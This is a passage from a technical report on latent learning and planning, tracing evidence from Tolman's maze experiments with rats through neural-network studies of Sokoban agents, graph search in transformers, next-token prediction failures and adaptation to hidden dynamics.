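The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleague C. H. Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with one trial a day. One group of rats always found food in the goal box, a second never did, and a third found none until day 11. By day 12 the third group did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary. Another textbook, *Predictive Learning and Human Potential*, explains that if the third group had learned nothing in the first ten days, its errors should have fallen gradually from day 11, as the first group's had from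 day 1. One rewarded trial seems too little to learn a whole maze, so the rats had probably learned most of it already.

Ormrod (2008) notes that such results cast doubt on the law of effect, the principle that animals learn the responses that bring reward. Clark Hull built the most complete theory of this kind. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how, in Hull's theory, food reduces a hungry rat's drive, which strengthens the link between what the rat sensed and what it did. Such a habit resembles a cached action value. Tolman argued that rats instead link one stimulus to another and so learn what leads to what. He later called the combined knowledge a *cognitive map*.

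He inferred that the rats stored the layout without a reward, then used it to work out a route once they knew where the food was. In this report's terms, storing the layout is learning a world model, and working out the route is planning with it.

### Did the rats need a map?

Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale explained the sudden drop without either step. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Philip Jensen, 1957) sets out their argument. Even without food, a rat slowly forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than of entering a blind alley. Finding food adds a second drive, which the sight of the maze arouses on the next trial, and drive multiplies habit. If the two habits have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, raising the total drive from 1 to 5 widens the gap between the two tendencies from 0.1 to 0.5. Errors then fall abruptly, although the rat has learned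 almost nothing new and has no map.

Jensen favoured a different explanation, that rats tire of blind alleys because the alleys confine them. They learn to avoid the alleys while exploring, so they seem to know the route when food arrives. He tested this with 77 rats in a maze with movable blocks. The experimental rats explored it for six hours over two days, while the control rats stayed in a smaller maze. When the maze had blind alleys, the explorers did better than the controls once food appeared. They had no advantage if Jensen had closed off the blind alleys during exploration, so that they saw only the correct path, or if the maze had no blind alleys and many routes led to the food.

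These failures are hard to reconcile with Tolman's view, since a rat with a map should have benefited each time. But they are weaker evidence than Jensen thought, because he had few rats in each group and because knowing the layout saves fewer steps when many routes lead to the food.

In *The Role of Local, Distal, and Global Information in Latent Spatial Learning*, Gilroy and Pearce (2014) ran a cleaner test of the habit explanations by repeatedly placing rats on a submerged platform in one corner of a square pool whose walls differed in brightness. The rats didn't swim to the platform, so they had no chance to learn which movements led to it. When Gilroy and Pearce later removed the platform and released the rats in the pool, the rats spent most of their time in the corner where it had been. So rats can learn where something is without practising a response. But they recognised the corner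 by its own walls or by the two walls opposite, and Gilroy and Pearce found no evidence that they had learned how the platform related to the shape of the pool as a whole.

The evidence for an overall map is weaker still. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food along a runway with several right-angled turns, then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the same platform. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that led almost directly to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments with this design, including the original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them, and preferred paths next to the blocked one in 32 per cent.

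These failures don't refute latent learning, because a rat could know which corridor follows which without knowing the distances and directions that a shortcut requires. But they are a reason not to read too much into the word "map". *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Robert Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed as a persistent error the statement that only a cognitive map can explain latent learning.

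### Why it matters how the rats explored

Karn and Porter (1946) found that some ways of exploring a maze help rats more than others, which suggests that rats don't simply record the layout. Two groups of rats explored a maze for five days. In one group, each trial ended when the rat reached the place that would later contain food. In the other, the experimenters removed the rats from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned the route to food faster than rats that hadn't explored, and the first group learned fastest. Sutherland and Linggard (1982) reported a related result for rats searching for a platform in a pool. Rats familiar with a platform in the wrong place were at first slower to find the right one than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

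*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that the rats stored expected future visits, which depend on how the animal has been moving. In the maze with exits X, Y and Z, when a reward of 10 appears at X, an agent that has always ended up there values turning left at 8.1, but one that has picked its doors at random values it at only 4.05. In a long maze, where the values at the start are small and the estimates contain errors, the larger value makes the correct turn easier to pick out.

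Menezes and colleagues trained a neural network version of the successor representation in a 10 × 10 grid and in a copy of Tolman's maze. The agents explored for 50 trials without reward, then completed 50 trials with reward. All of them learned faster than an agent that had not explored, and those whose exploratory trials had ended at the future goal learned fastest. The type of exploration made no such difference for a comparison agent, Dyna-DQN, which they class as model-based.

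To imitate the time that rats spend confined in a goal box, Menezes and colleagues repeatedly replayed a transition from the goal to itself, except in the agents that could stop anywhere. This weakens the explanation, because the replay raises the stored number for the goal, so some of the advantage may come from the replay and not from the way the agents moved. The real rats may have learned faster simply because they were rewarded at the future goal. *Tell me why* (2024), a review of research on episodic memory, notes that getting out of a maze is itself a small reward, and Karn and Porter's fastest learners always got out at the future goal.

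One-way doors, which stopped the simulated agents from turning back, changed their exploration more directly. With trials limited to 500 steps, a successor-representation agent that had explored Tolman's maze without doors failed to master it, but one that had explored with doors mastered it after they were removed. Neither agent received a reward during exploration, so the difference came from the sequences of places they had experienced.

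### Objects that were never goals

Tolman got further evidence from rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. They passed food and water in a maze without taking any, and later, when hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. Philip Jensen described the results of such experiments as highly contradictory, but the experiments are a good model for a test of neural networks. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Latent learning*.

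The mazes are grids of small rooms containing 20 objects. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and receives the name of an object to find. In each maze, 15 objects serve as goals during training and five never do, although the agent passes them many times. The five held-out objects differ from maze to maze, so the agent learns to search for every kind of object in some maze. At test, the agent must find the five held-out objects in a maze it has trained in.

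Lampinen and colleagues trained one set of agents by reinforcement learning on images of 3,072 mazes, some of which came up far more often than others. They trained another set to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. Both sets of agents did much worse on the five held-out objects than on the trained ones. They found some of the held-out objects, but an agent can do that by wandering.

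Two simpler tasks show more exactly what went wrong. In the first, a network learns 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into other symbols. Some training documents list a codebook's full definition, others give a message and its translation, and others give both. For some codebooks, certain symbols appear in the definition but never in a translated message. After training, the network can recite these definitions correctly and can translate the missing symbols if the definition is in its input, but it almost always fails to translate them from memory.

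The second task uses reversed facts. A network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?", but it often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless its input includes the original sentence. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 invented facts of this kind and on the reversals of 19,800 of them. It scored near zero on the other 200 reversals.

In both tasks the network has the fact and the skill but doesn't combine them. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to *parametric learning*, in which training stores everything in the network's weights. They compared it with a form of episodic memory that puts records of past episodes back into the network's input. The experimenters acted as an "oracle", choosing at least one relevant record each time and usually adding some irrelevant ones. With this help, the networks did very well on the missing symbols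 and the missing reversals.

Retrieval helped less in the mazes. Agents with retrieval found significantly more of the held-out objects than agents without it, but far fewer of them than of the objects they had been trained to find. The imitating agents also had a lot of help, because Lampinen and colleagues had to choose recorded routes that began near the agent's current position and had the object in view at some point. An agent could succeed by following the recorded route until the object appeared, which would be a flexible use of memory but wouldn't require comparing routes.

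The networks also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. Some training documents contained both a fact and its reversal, so the network could practise inferring one from the other. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, success on the missing reversals fell to about 12 per cent, even with retrieval. On the codebooks, success was about 6 per cent after the equivalent change. Maze agents trained by reinforcement learning needed episodes with several goals in the same maze, so that remembering what they passed on the way to one goal could help them reach a later one. They also needed many mazes. With 100 instead of 3,072, retrieval no longer produced strong results on the held-out objects. An agent that meets the same few mazes repeatedly can store the routes in its weights, so it gains less from learning to use a record.

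Retrieval solves only part of the problem, since in ordinary use nobody picks out the right memory. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in episodic memory, helps rats in a similar way, but the evidence is mixed. A 1968 experiment found no latent learning in rats with a damaged hippocampus, while a 1982 experiment did find it.

### What the training loss leaves out

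Training on a set of goals $G$ adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss such as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g \in G} \mathbb{E}_s\left[\, \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s, g),\, a^*(s, g)\big) \right],$$

where $a^*(s,g)$ is the best action for goal $g$ in state $s$, and $\ell$ penalises the policy $\pi_\theta$ for choosing anything else. If $G$ contains only exits X and Y, where room A's second door leads affects neither route. A network that stores this fact and a network that doesn't can have exactly the same loss, so training has no reason to prefer the first.

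Adding Z to the goals would change this, and so would adding a second loss for predicting what the agent will observe next. To predict the view beyond the second door, the network has to store something about Z, even if Z never becomes a goal. Prediction can therefore teach the network things that no goal has yet required. But the network needs observations from beyond that door to learn from, and once the agent has become good at reaching X and Y, it stops opening the door unless something makes it explore.

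The experiments also show that prediction may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues' text-based networks learned to predict everything in their training sequences, including the full codebook definitions and the maze observations, and the agents trained on images had to reconstruct what they saw. All of them still failed when the new task required the information in a different form. A network can reduce its loss by learning to recall definitions and, separately, to translate the practised symbols. A single table used for both would have passed the test, but the loss did not require one.

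A planner has this link by design, because it applies the same model to any goal it receives, including goals absent from training. So a prediction loss is more useful to an agent that already searches than to one that has only learned to react to named goals.

Training on more goals is the other remedy. Relabelling past runs, as in hindsight experience replay, would make a practice goal of every object the agent passed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such methods require more computation during training and a guess about which goals will matter. Retrieval avoids that guess because it happens after the goal is known, but the agent then has to find the right record among everything it has stored.

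Agents can sometimes learn facts that no goal requires by learning facts that one does. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, networks without retrieval answered many held-out questions when related facts strongly hinted at the answers. If all the other birds have wings, for example, a network can guess that eagles do. Similarly, an untrained object beside a trained one in a maze would be easy to reach if the agent had learned that they were neighbours. With 15 goals spread through each maze, the agents had probably learned routes to most of the rooms, but they may not have linked an object's name to its room. The experiment doesn't show whether they failed for this reason or because they hadn't learned the route. Asking the agent to go to the trained object nearest the target would help distinguish the two.

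Varying goals in a fixed world therefore teaches an agent a reusable model of only what those goals depend on, which can be much less than the agent has seen. For example, relabelling every object along a corridor as a goal would teach the agent how to reach each one, but the agent would have no reason to remember which side doors were locked until a goal or a prediction depended on that.

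## New layouts in plain view: where networks learn to plan

Suppose a caretaker locks a different set of side doors before every episode and hangs an up-to-date plan of the building on the wall at S. Remembering the route or which doors were locked last time is now useless. But before it takes a step, the agent can see everything it needs to work out a new route.

In a fixed maze, training can store answers in the network's weights, as directions, cached values or a successor representation. If the layout is new every time, the weights can usefully hold only what stays the same between episodes, namely how moves work and how to turn a picture of the maze into a route. New layouts make $N$ large in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, provided they need different routes.

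A network can also get from a picture to a route without searching, by following a rule such as "head for the exit and turn right at walls", which may be good enough in easy mazes. Whether training goes beyond such rules depends on how new the layouts are to the network, how many steps ahead it must look to tell a good first move from a bad one, and how much it can compute before it has to move. Many experiments increase all three together, so it is hard to say which one produced the planning.

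### Extra time before the first move

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled board until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 board with four boxes. The networks got a reward for finishing a level, a smaller one for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every move.

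The main network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs three layers three times, updating each square's numbers from those of the neighbouring squares. It carries the numbers over to the next move. Nothing in the design generates candidate moves, simulates their results or compares them. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that different networks solved.

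| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| Large feedforward network (ResNet) | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, built around simulated moves | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM without a grid | 5 | 74 |
| VIN, built around Bellman updates | 12 | 56 |

The DRC beat networks whose designers had built in some of a planner's structure. But a high score doesn't show that a network plans. The ResNet solved 96 per cent even though it can't carry a half-finished plan from one move to the next.

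After training, Guez and colleagues made the DRC stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level, so that it could keep computing while the board stayed the same. This improved its results by about 5 per cent on harder levels, which a smaller network had failed ten times in a row. The LSTM without a grid did not improve. A network that had only memorised a response to each kind of board would not benefit from the extra time.

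Still, any procedure that works in stages would benefit. For example, a network could write 0 on a maze's exit, 1 on the open squares next to it, 2 on the squares next to those, and so on until the numbers reached the agent, which would then always step to a lower number. This takes as many rounds as the route has steps, and it finds the shortest route without trying out any sequence of moves. Researchers had to look inside the DRC to find out what it was computing.

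### The plan inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC on 8 × 8 boards and tried to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers that one layer stores for each square. The probe did far better than one that saw only the board. Its predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

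When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, these routes became more accurate with each round of computation. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. These are selected examples, but the agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the routes appeared.

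A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing that information changed the agent's route. They built levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activations at the squares of the short path, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent followed the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of levels. The same method worked for the route of a box in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30 per cent of the time for the agent's path, and between 4 and 32 per cent for the box. They had marked only the beginning of the long path, so the network must have filled in the rest itself.

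Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how it does this, using a DRC of the same size trained on 10 × 10 boards. They could read the routes without a probe. A *channel* is one of the numbers the network keeps for every square, and in 59 of the 96 channels a high value at a square means something like "a box here will go right". Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

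Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right across open floor. The network's first filters switch on a few route squares beside the box and beside the target. In every round, other weights extend these pieces by a square or so, more strongly straight ahead than around turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a piece of route, erasing it. With no obstacles here, two complete routes form, down-then-right and right-then-down. At the box's square, "down" and "right" suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active.

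This is good evidence of a search over alternatives. The network holds two routes at once, drops routes that run into obstacles, and acts on the one that is left. It also has part of a world model, because the extending weights encode which square a push takes a box to, but this is much less than predicting the whole board after each push. Its comparison of routes is crude, though. The network doesn't record how long a route is, and it tends to choose shorter routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

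They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of system Hubinger and colleagues described six years earlier. The network's search fits that definition well, but its internal objective is harder to identify because the same activity both marks a route and serves as its score. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. In the first network, 21 channels remain unexplained.

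The network reaches its answer by building and discarding candidate routes, whereas a fixed rule would give each pattern of walls its answer directly. The procedure is still, in a sense, a learned rule for reading routes off a picture, because Bush and colleagues found that routes form even on boards from which they had removed the agent. The design of the DRC makes this procedure easier, because it gives every square of the board its own place in the network and lets neighbours interact. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

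### Novelty, depth and computation

Sokoban provides a lot of novelty, and Guez and colleagues tested the effect of reducing it by training the DRC and a smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move, on only 10,000 levels. The smaller network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on its training levels, compared with 6.5 points lower for the full DRC. So, given the same amount of novelty, the full DRC learned a fairly general method while the smaller network did a lot of memorising. The full DRC does about three times as much computation, but it also has more weights, so computation may not fully explain the difference.

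Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set gives the network a natural path from easy levels to hard ones. If so, besides making memorising useless, varied layouts provide puzzles that an untrained network can solve by luck, which matters because training needs some early successes to strengthen.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of computation separately from the number of weights. Its network applies one transformer block up to 16 times, stopping when its choice of action no longer changes. On the same 900,000 Sokoban levels, a network that applied the block once learned nothing useful. The looped network solved roughly twice as many levels as one with 16 separate blocks, which had 16 times as many weights. Versions limited to four or eight loops did substantially worse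 than the full one. New layouts therefore can't produce planning in a network with too little computation to carry it out.

In levels it solved, the looped network used about six loops on average with one push left and more than ten with 19 pushes left. This pattern did not appear in levels it failed. Longer plans seem to take longer to compute, but boards with many pushes left also tend to have more boxes out of place, and the network may be reacting to that.

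Its plans are vague about distant moves. Rusch and colleagues trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution from the network's internal state. Accuracy on the next push rose from 50 per cent after one loop to 75 per cent after 16. On the sixteenth push it rose only from 27 to 30 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. That may be enough for a network that can compute again after every move. Improving with extra computation doesn't by itself show planning, since extra computation also helped a lot in several robot-arm tasks that the researchers chose because they need less planning.

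A network can spread its computation over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban networks need fewer layers per move if they carry their internal state from one move to the next, apparently because a shallow network keeps planning after it starts walking. This works only if the first few moves do no damage. Rusch and colleagues describe *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as proving that, on some tasks, policies with more computation succeed and extend to longer horizons where policies with less computation fail.

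The DRC also eventually fails when levels require deeper plans, even if nothing else about the task is new. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network to solve a 40 × 40 level, far larger than any it had trained on, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network had learned a general method, but without this change its signal was too weak to keep such long routes stable. On the hardest set of 10 × 10 levels, a nine-layer network trained by Guez and colleagues solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent, but took ten hours.

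### Learning when to simulate a route

Unlike the DRC, which had to develop its own way of planning, the network in Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar's *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) was given a way to plan and had to learn when to use it. Each 20-second episode used a new 4 × 4 maze with visible walls and a hidden goal. After finding the goal once, the network had to return to it as often as possible from random starting points. At every step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or simulate up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. The simulation used the network's own predictions of where each move would lead and where the goal was, so it added no new information. The 8 million training episodes covered at most 3 per cent of the 270 million possible combinations of maze and goal.

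The trained network chose to simulate on about 30 per cent of its steps. When the researchers forced it to run more simulations before setting off, it needed fewer moves to get back to the goal, and it kept improving up to at least 15 simulations. Most of the benefit disappeared when they withheld the results from the network, so it came from the simulated routes and not just from extra time. A simulation that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first move of that route, and one that missed made it less likely.

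This is literally planning with a world model, but only part of it is learned. The network learned to make predictions, when to simulate and how to use the results, while the designers supplied the loop that turns predictions into imagined routes. The timing was sensible, with more simulation when the network was far from the goal and at the start of a trial, where 94 people doing the same task also paused for longer. Beyond that, the network matches people only loosely. Its tendency to simulate had a correlation of 0.19 with human thinking time, which fell to 0.07 after allowing for distance.

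Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. While a rat sits still, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in sequences that trace a path through the maze. These paths avoided the current walls more often than expected by chance and passed through the goal unusually often. Rats were also more likely to take the first step of a path if it reached the goal. A rat that had already decided where to go might show the same pattern, so the recordings don't establish that the sequences guide the choice. But they suggest that rats update their model of a maze when its walls change, which Tolman couldn't test because his mazes stayed the same.

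### Graphs written out as lists

A board is laid out as a picture, so a network with an internal grid can follow it square by square. In graph problems, the layout is a shuffled list of links, such as "4 leads to 9", and the network has to work out which links connect. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such lists, with a new graph in every example. Given a start and a goal, the transformer had to name the next node on a path between them.

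The researchers measured depth by *lookahead*, the number of steps one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is only two. In graphs with random links, it is nearly always one or two. A transformer trained on 883 million such graphs was unreliable at larger lookaheads, including some that had occasionally come up in training. Another transformer also saw new layouts throughout training, but it often had to search far ahead, because the researchers had built its graphs to make all lookaheads up to 20 equally common and shortcuts useless. It was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tried.

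*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports a sharper failure. Two-layer transformers learned to predict which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected, and got nearly all unseen random graphs entirely right. They got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes. They also failed on two separate groups of ten in which every node links directly to all the others in its group. The networks' limited depth can't explain that second failure, because any two connected nodes are one step apart. The networks had apparently learned what connected nodes tend to look like in random graphs. New layouts of a single kind can still share regularities that make search unnecessary.

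Saparov and colleagues found that the successful networks used a method they call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, the next layer can merge the two sets and record that 1 reaches 5. Since merging can double the distance covered, three layers could cover up to eight steps. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because their training never required more. One network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

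This is a thorough search because it simultaneously works out what can be reached from every node. The network's weights hold a way of combining links. The network doesn't need to have learned a model of any particular graph, since the list of links already shows where each step leads.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer's lookahead can grow exponentially with its number of layers. They construct transformers with $k \ge 3$ layers that look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight.

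A network does not always learn what it can represent. Saparov and colleagues found that when they fixed the number of layers at eight, training became less likely to succeed as they allowed larger graphs. At 31 nodes, larger networks did not learn more reliably. The researchers then let the networks write out a depth-first search, going down one branch and backing up at dead ends, so that each output required only a small step. Three layers were enough for this, but the networks still struggled as the graphs grew. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to unseen graphs. Their proof assumes carefully curated training data and idealised gradient descent, so it does not contradict Saparov and colleagues' findings.

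Saparov and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they concluded that scale alone would not make transformers good at search. Their networks were tiny and trained only on graphs, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models or a curriculum from easy to hard might succeed.

### A star that defeats next-token training

The simplest graph is the hardest case to explain. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave networks the kind of star that Noroozizadeh and colleagues later used, but with a new star in every example. The network sees the star's links in random order, its centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out that arm, starting from the centre. Suppose the centre is S, the arms are S–4–9–2 and S–7–1–6, and the goal is 6. The only real decision is whether to begin with 4 or 7. Working backwards from the goal makes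 the choice easy, since 1 leads to 6 and 7 leads to 1.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2 and one that wasn't a transformer, on 200,000 stars with random labels. On new stars of the same shape, the networks picked the right arm about as often as they would have by guessing, which is one time in five for a star with five arms.

Next-token training causes this because the network sees the correct answer up to each step it learns. To predict 1, it only needs to look at the preceding 7 and find the link that starts with 7. It quickly learns this lookup, which handles every node except the first. After that, only the first node provides a training signal for tracing the arm back from the goal, and the network must get several steps right at once before any of them improves its prediction. The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on the lookup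 by supplying a random first node. The networks nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the same path in reverse order, starting from the goal, even networks trained from scratch could learn it, so neither depth nor computation was the obstacle. Hiding the earlier part of the correct answer during training also worked on some of the easier stars, but on most stars the networks then couldn't fit the training data. Every star was new, which made the task harder here, since networks can solve it on a single star that they have memorized.

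Next-token training may not prevent planning in general. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the star is a fragile special case. Frydenlund confirmed that standard training fails even on a star with nine nodes, but it succeeded on small stars after minor changes, such as masking or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training, or listing the links of each arm in order. His explanation is that the original task gives the network no way to learn the backward trace in pieces, and each change provides one. For example, if the network can't see the 7, it has to predict 1 by tracing back a single step from 6, which is part of what it must do to predict the first node. These changes all became less reliable when the stars had more or longer arms.

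Training the network to predict several nodes at once has a similar effect. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that small transformers trained this way work backwards from the goal, and that an eight-layer network shows much the same pattern on stars with five arms.

Learning in pieces may also be why the Sokoban networks succeeded. They never saw a correct solution, so they had none to copy. They earned a reward for each box they pushed onto a target, and many of their levels were easy, so planning two or three pushes ahead earned rewards long before they could plan twenty.

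## Hidden changes in dynamics: robustness, identification and fast adaptation

The Sokoban networks could see every wall before they moved, but a map doesn't show friction, the weight of a load or a worn motor. An agent can discover a change in one of these only from how the world responds to its actions. If the hidden quantity $\theta$ takes a new value at the start of each episode, one solution is a cautious policy that works acceptably well for every value. Another is a policy that estimates $\theta$ from recent experience and acts on the estimate. A more sophisticated policy also tracks its uncertainty about $\theta$, and takes some actions purely to reduce it when the information is worth the reward given up.

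### A floor that may be slippery

A robot has to carry a tray across a floor that is either rough or slippery, with equal probability. The two floors look the same. Walking earns a reward of 7 on either floor. Running earns 10 on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot falls, for an average of 5. The robot can also scuff the floor with one foot first, which reveals $\theta$ but lowers its reward by 2. It would then run on a rough floor and walk on a slippery one, for an average of 8.5, or 6.5 after subtracting 2 for the test. Walking without a test earns 7, so this cautious policy is best and the robot has no reason to find out $\theta$.

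Now let a fast delivery be worth 20 and a fall cost 10. Running blind is still worth 5 and walking 7, but scuffing first earns $(20 + 7)/2 - 2 = 11.5$. In general, if the agent gives each value of $\theta$ a probability $b(\theta)$, a test that reveals $\theta$ at a cost $c$ pays when

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_a R_\theta(a) \; - \; c \;>\; \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_\theta(a),$$

where $R_\theta(a)$ is what action $a$ earns under $\theta$. On the left the action can depend on $\theta$, and on the right one action has to serve for all values. Hidden variation therefore makes identification worthwhile only if the best action changes with $\theta$, and by enough to cover the cost. The agent can also spread that cost. With the original payoffs and a floor that stays the same for ten episodes, one test earns $10 \times 8.5 - 2 = 83$ in total, while walking every time earns 70.

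The robot may not need the test at all. If it can feel its feet slide as it walks, ordinary walking reveals $\theta$ for free, and estimating $\theta$ from recent experience is enough. But if its feet never slide at walking pace, a robot that learns only from whatever happens to it will walk forever on a floor where it could have run. A policy that acts on its full uncertainty would scuff. It treats the probabilities $b$ as part of the state, updates them by Bayes' rule after each step,

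$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, T_\theta(s' \mid s, a),$$

and values an action for its effect on $b$ as well as on the world.

Finding the best policy of this kind takes a lot of planning, but an agent can carry it out without planning. In this example, the policy is "scuff, then run if the floor is rough", a fixed rule that training could store.

"Cautious" is also ambiguous, because training on random values of $\theta$ usually maximizes average reward, whereas adversarial training prepares the policy for the worst case. If nine floors in ten are rough, running earns an average of 9 under the original payoffs. A policy trained to maximize average reward would therefore run, while one trained for the worst case would still walk.

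### Estimating friction from the last few steps

Robot engineers began to randomize dynamics during training, a method called *domain randomization*, because no simulator matches a real robot exactly. If training covers a wide enough range of masses and frictions, the real robot may behave like one more sample from that range. In 2018 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues used this method to train a simulated arm to push a puck, and the policy then worked on a real arm without further training. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the arm as it moved instead of relying on one compromise for every arm.

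Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for four-legged robots in 2021, makes the estimate explicit. In simulation, one network learns to walk while it receives a compressed description of the true values of properties such as friction and load. A real robot has no access to these values, so a second network learns to estimate the description from recent states and actions. The robot then runs both networks and adapts within a fraction of a second. It reacts to an estimate of $\theta$ but doesn't compare the predicted results of different movements.

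A planner can also use this kind of estimate. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a small change in a pole's mass can spoil a learned model's predictions for the cart balancing it. They train one network to turn the last few transitions into a vector $z$, and a second to predict the next state from the current state, the action and $z$. During training, $z$ must also help to predict several steps ahead and to reconstruct earlier states from later ones, which makes it less likely to capture only what the next prediction needs. To choose actions, a hand-written planner samples many action sequences, shifts its sampling towards those with the best predicted results, and replans at every step. The researchers gave the planner the reward function, so the system had to infer only the dynamics.

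When simulated robots and poles had masses and lengths outside the training range, this method lost less performance than earlier methods that also planned with learned models. Lee and colleagues then gave $z$ to an ordinary policy with no planner, and that policy generalized better too. So a network that has correctly identified a hidden mass may be using it to plan or just to react, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

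Recent work treats robust training and fast adaptation as closely related. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses one definition for both, a family of tasks that share states and actions but differ in transitions, rewards or both. Its method also chooses which tasks to practise next by predicting how hard they will be for the current policy. What the policy can remember largely determines whether it becomes cautious or adaptive, because without memory the robot on the unknown floor can only compromise between the possible floors.

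### Learning with the weights fixed

Besides holding an estimate of friction, a memory can let a network learn new problems while its weights stay fixed. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a small recurrent network on a long series of problems with two levers, each with its own probability of reward. The probabilities changed every episode, and the network never saw them. Its inputs included its previous action and the reward that followed. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both levers, gradually settled on the better one, and did about as well as standard algorithms designed for such problems.

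Because the weights were frozen, this learning had to take place in the network's changing activity. Training had produced a second learning procedure, adapted to the problems the network was trained on. For example, when the two probabilities always added up to 1, the network learned to use that fact and found the better lever sooner. In another task, where the odds of reward held steady in some periods and kept reversing in others, the network adjusted to recent rewards more quickly in the unstable periods, as people do.

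In the same paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained the network on a version of the two-step task that psychologists use to measure planning. Suppose that choosing A leads, unusually, to the second stage that B normally leads to, and a reward follows. A learner with cached values tends to repeat A, whereas a planner switches to B, the better way back to that stage. The network switched to B, and an analysis that looked back over five trials gave the same model-based pattern, which appeared in all eight training runs. Nobody had programmed a planner, and the training algorithm was model-free.

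This experiment varied the chance of reward at each second stage, so it is evidence about hidden goals more than hidden dynamics. The pattern also has another explanation.

### A habit that resembles planning

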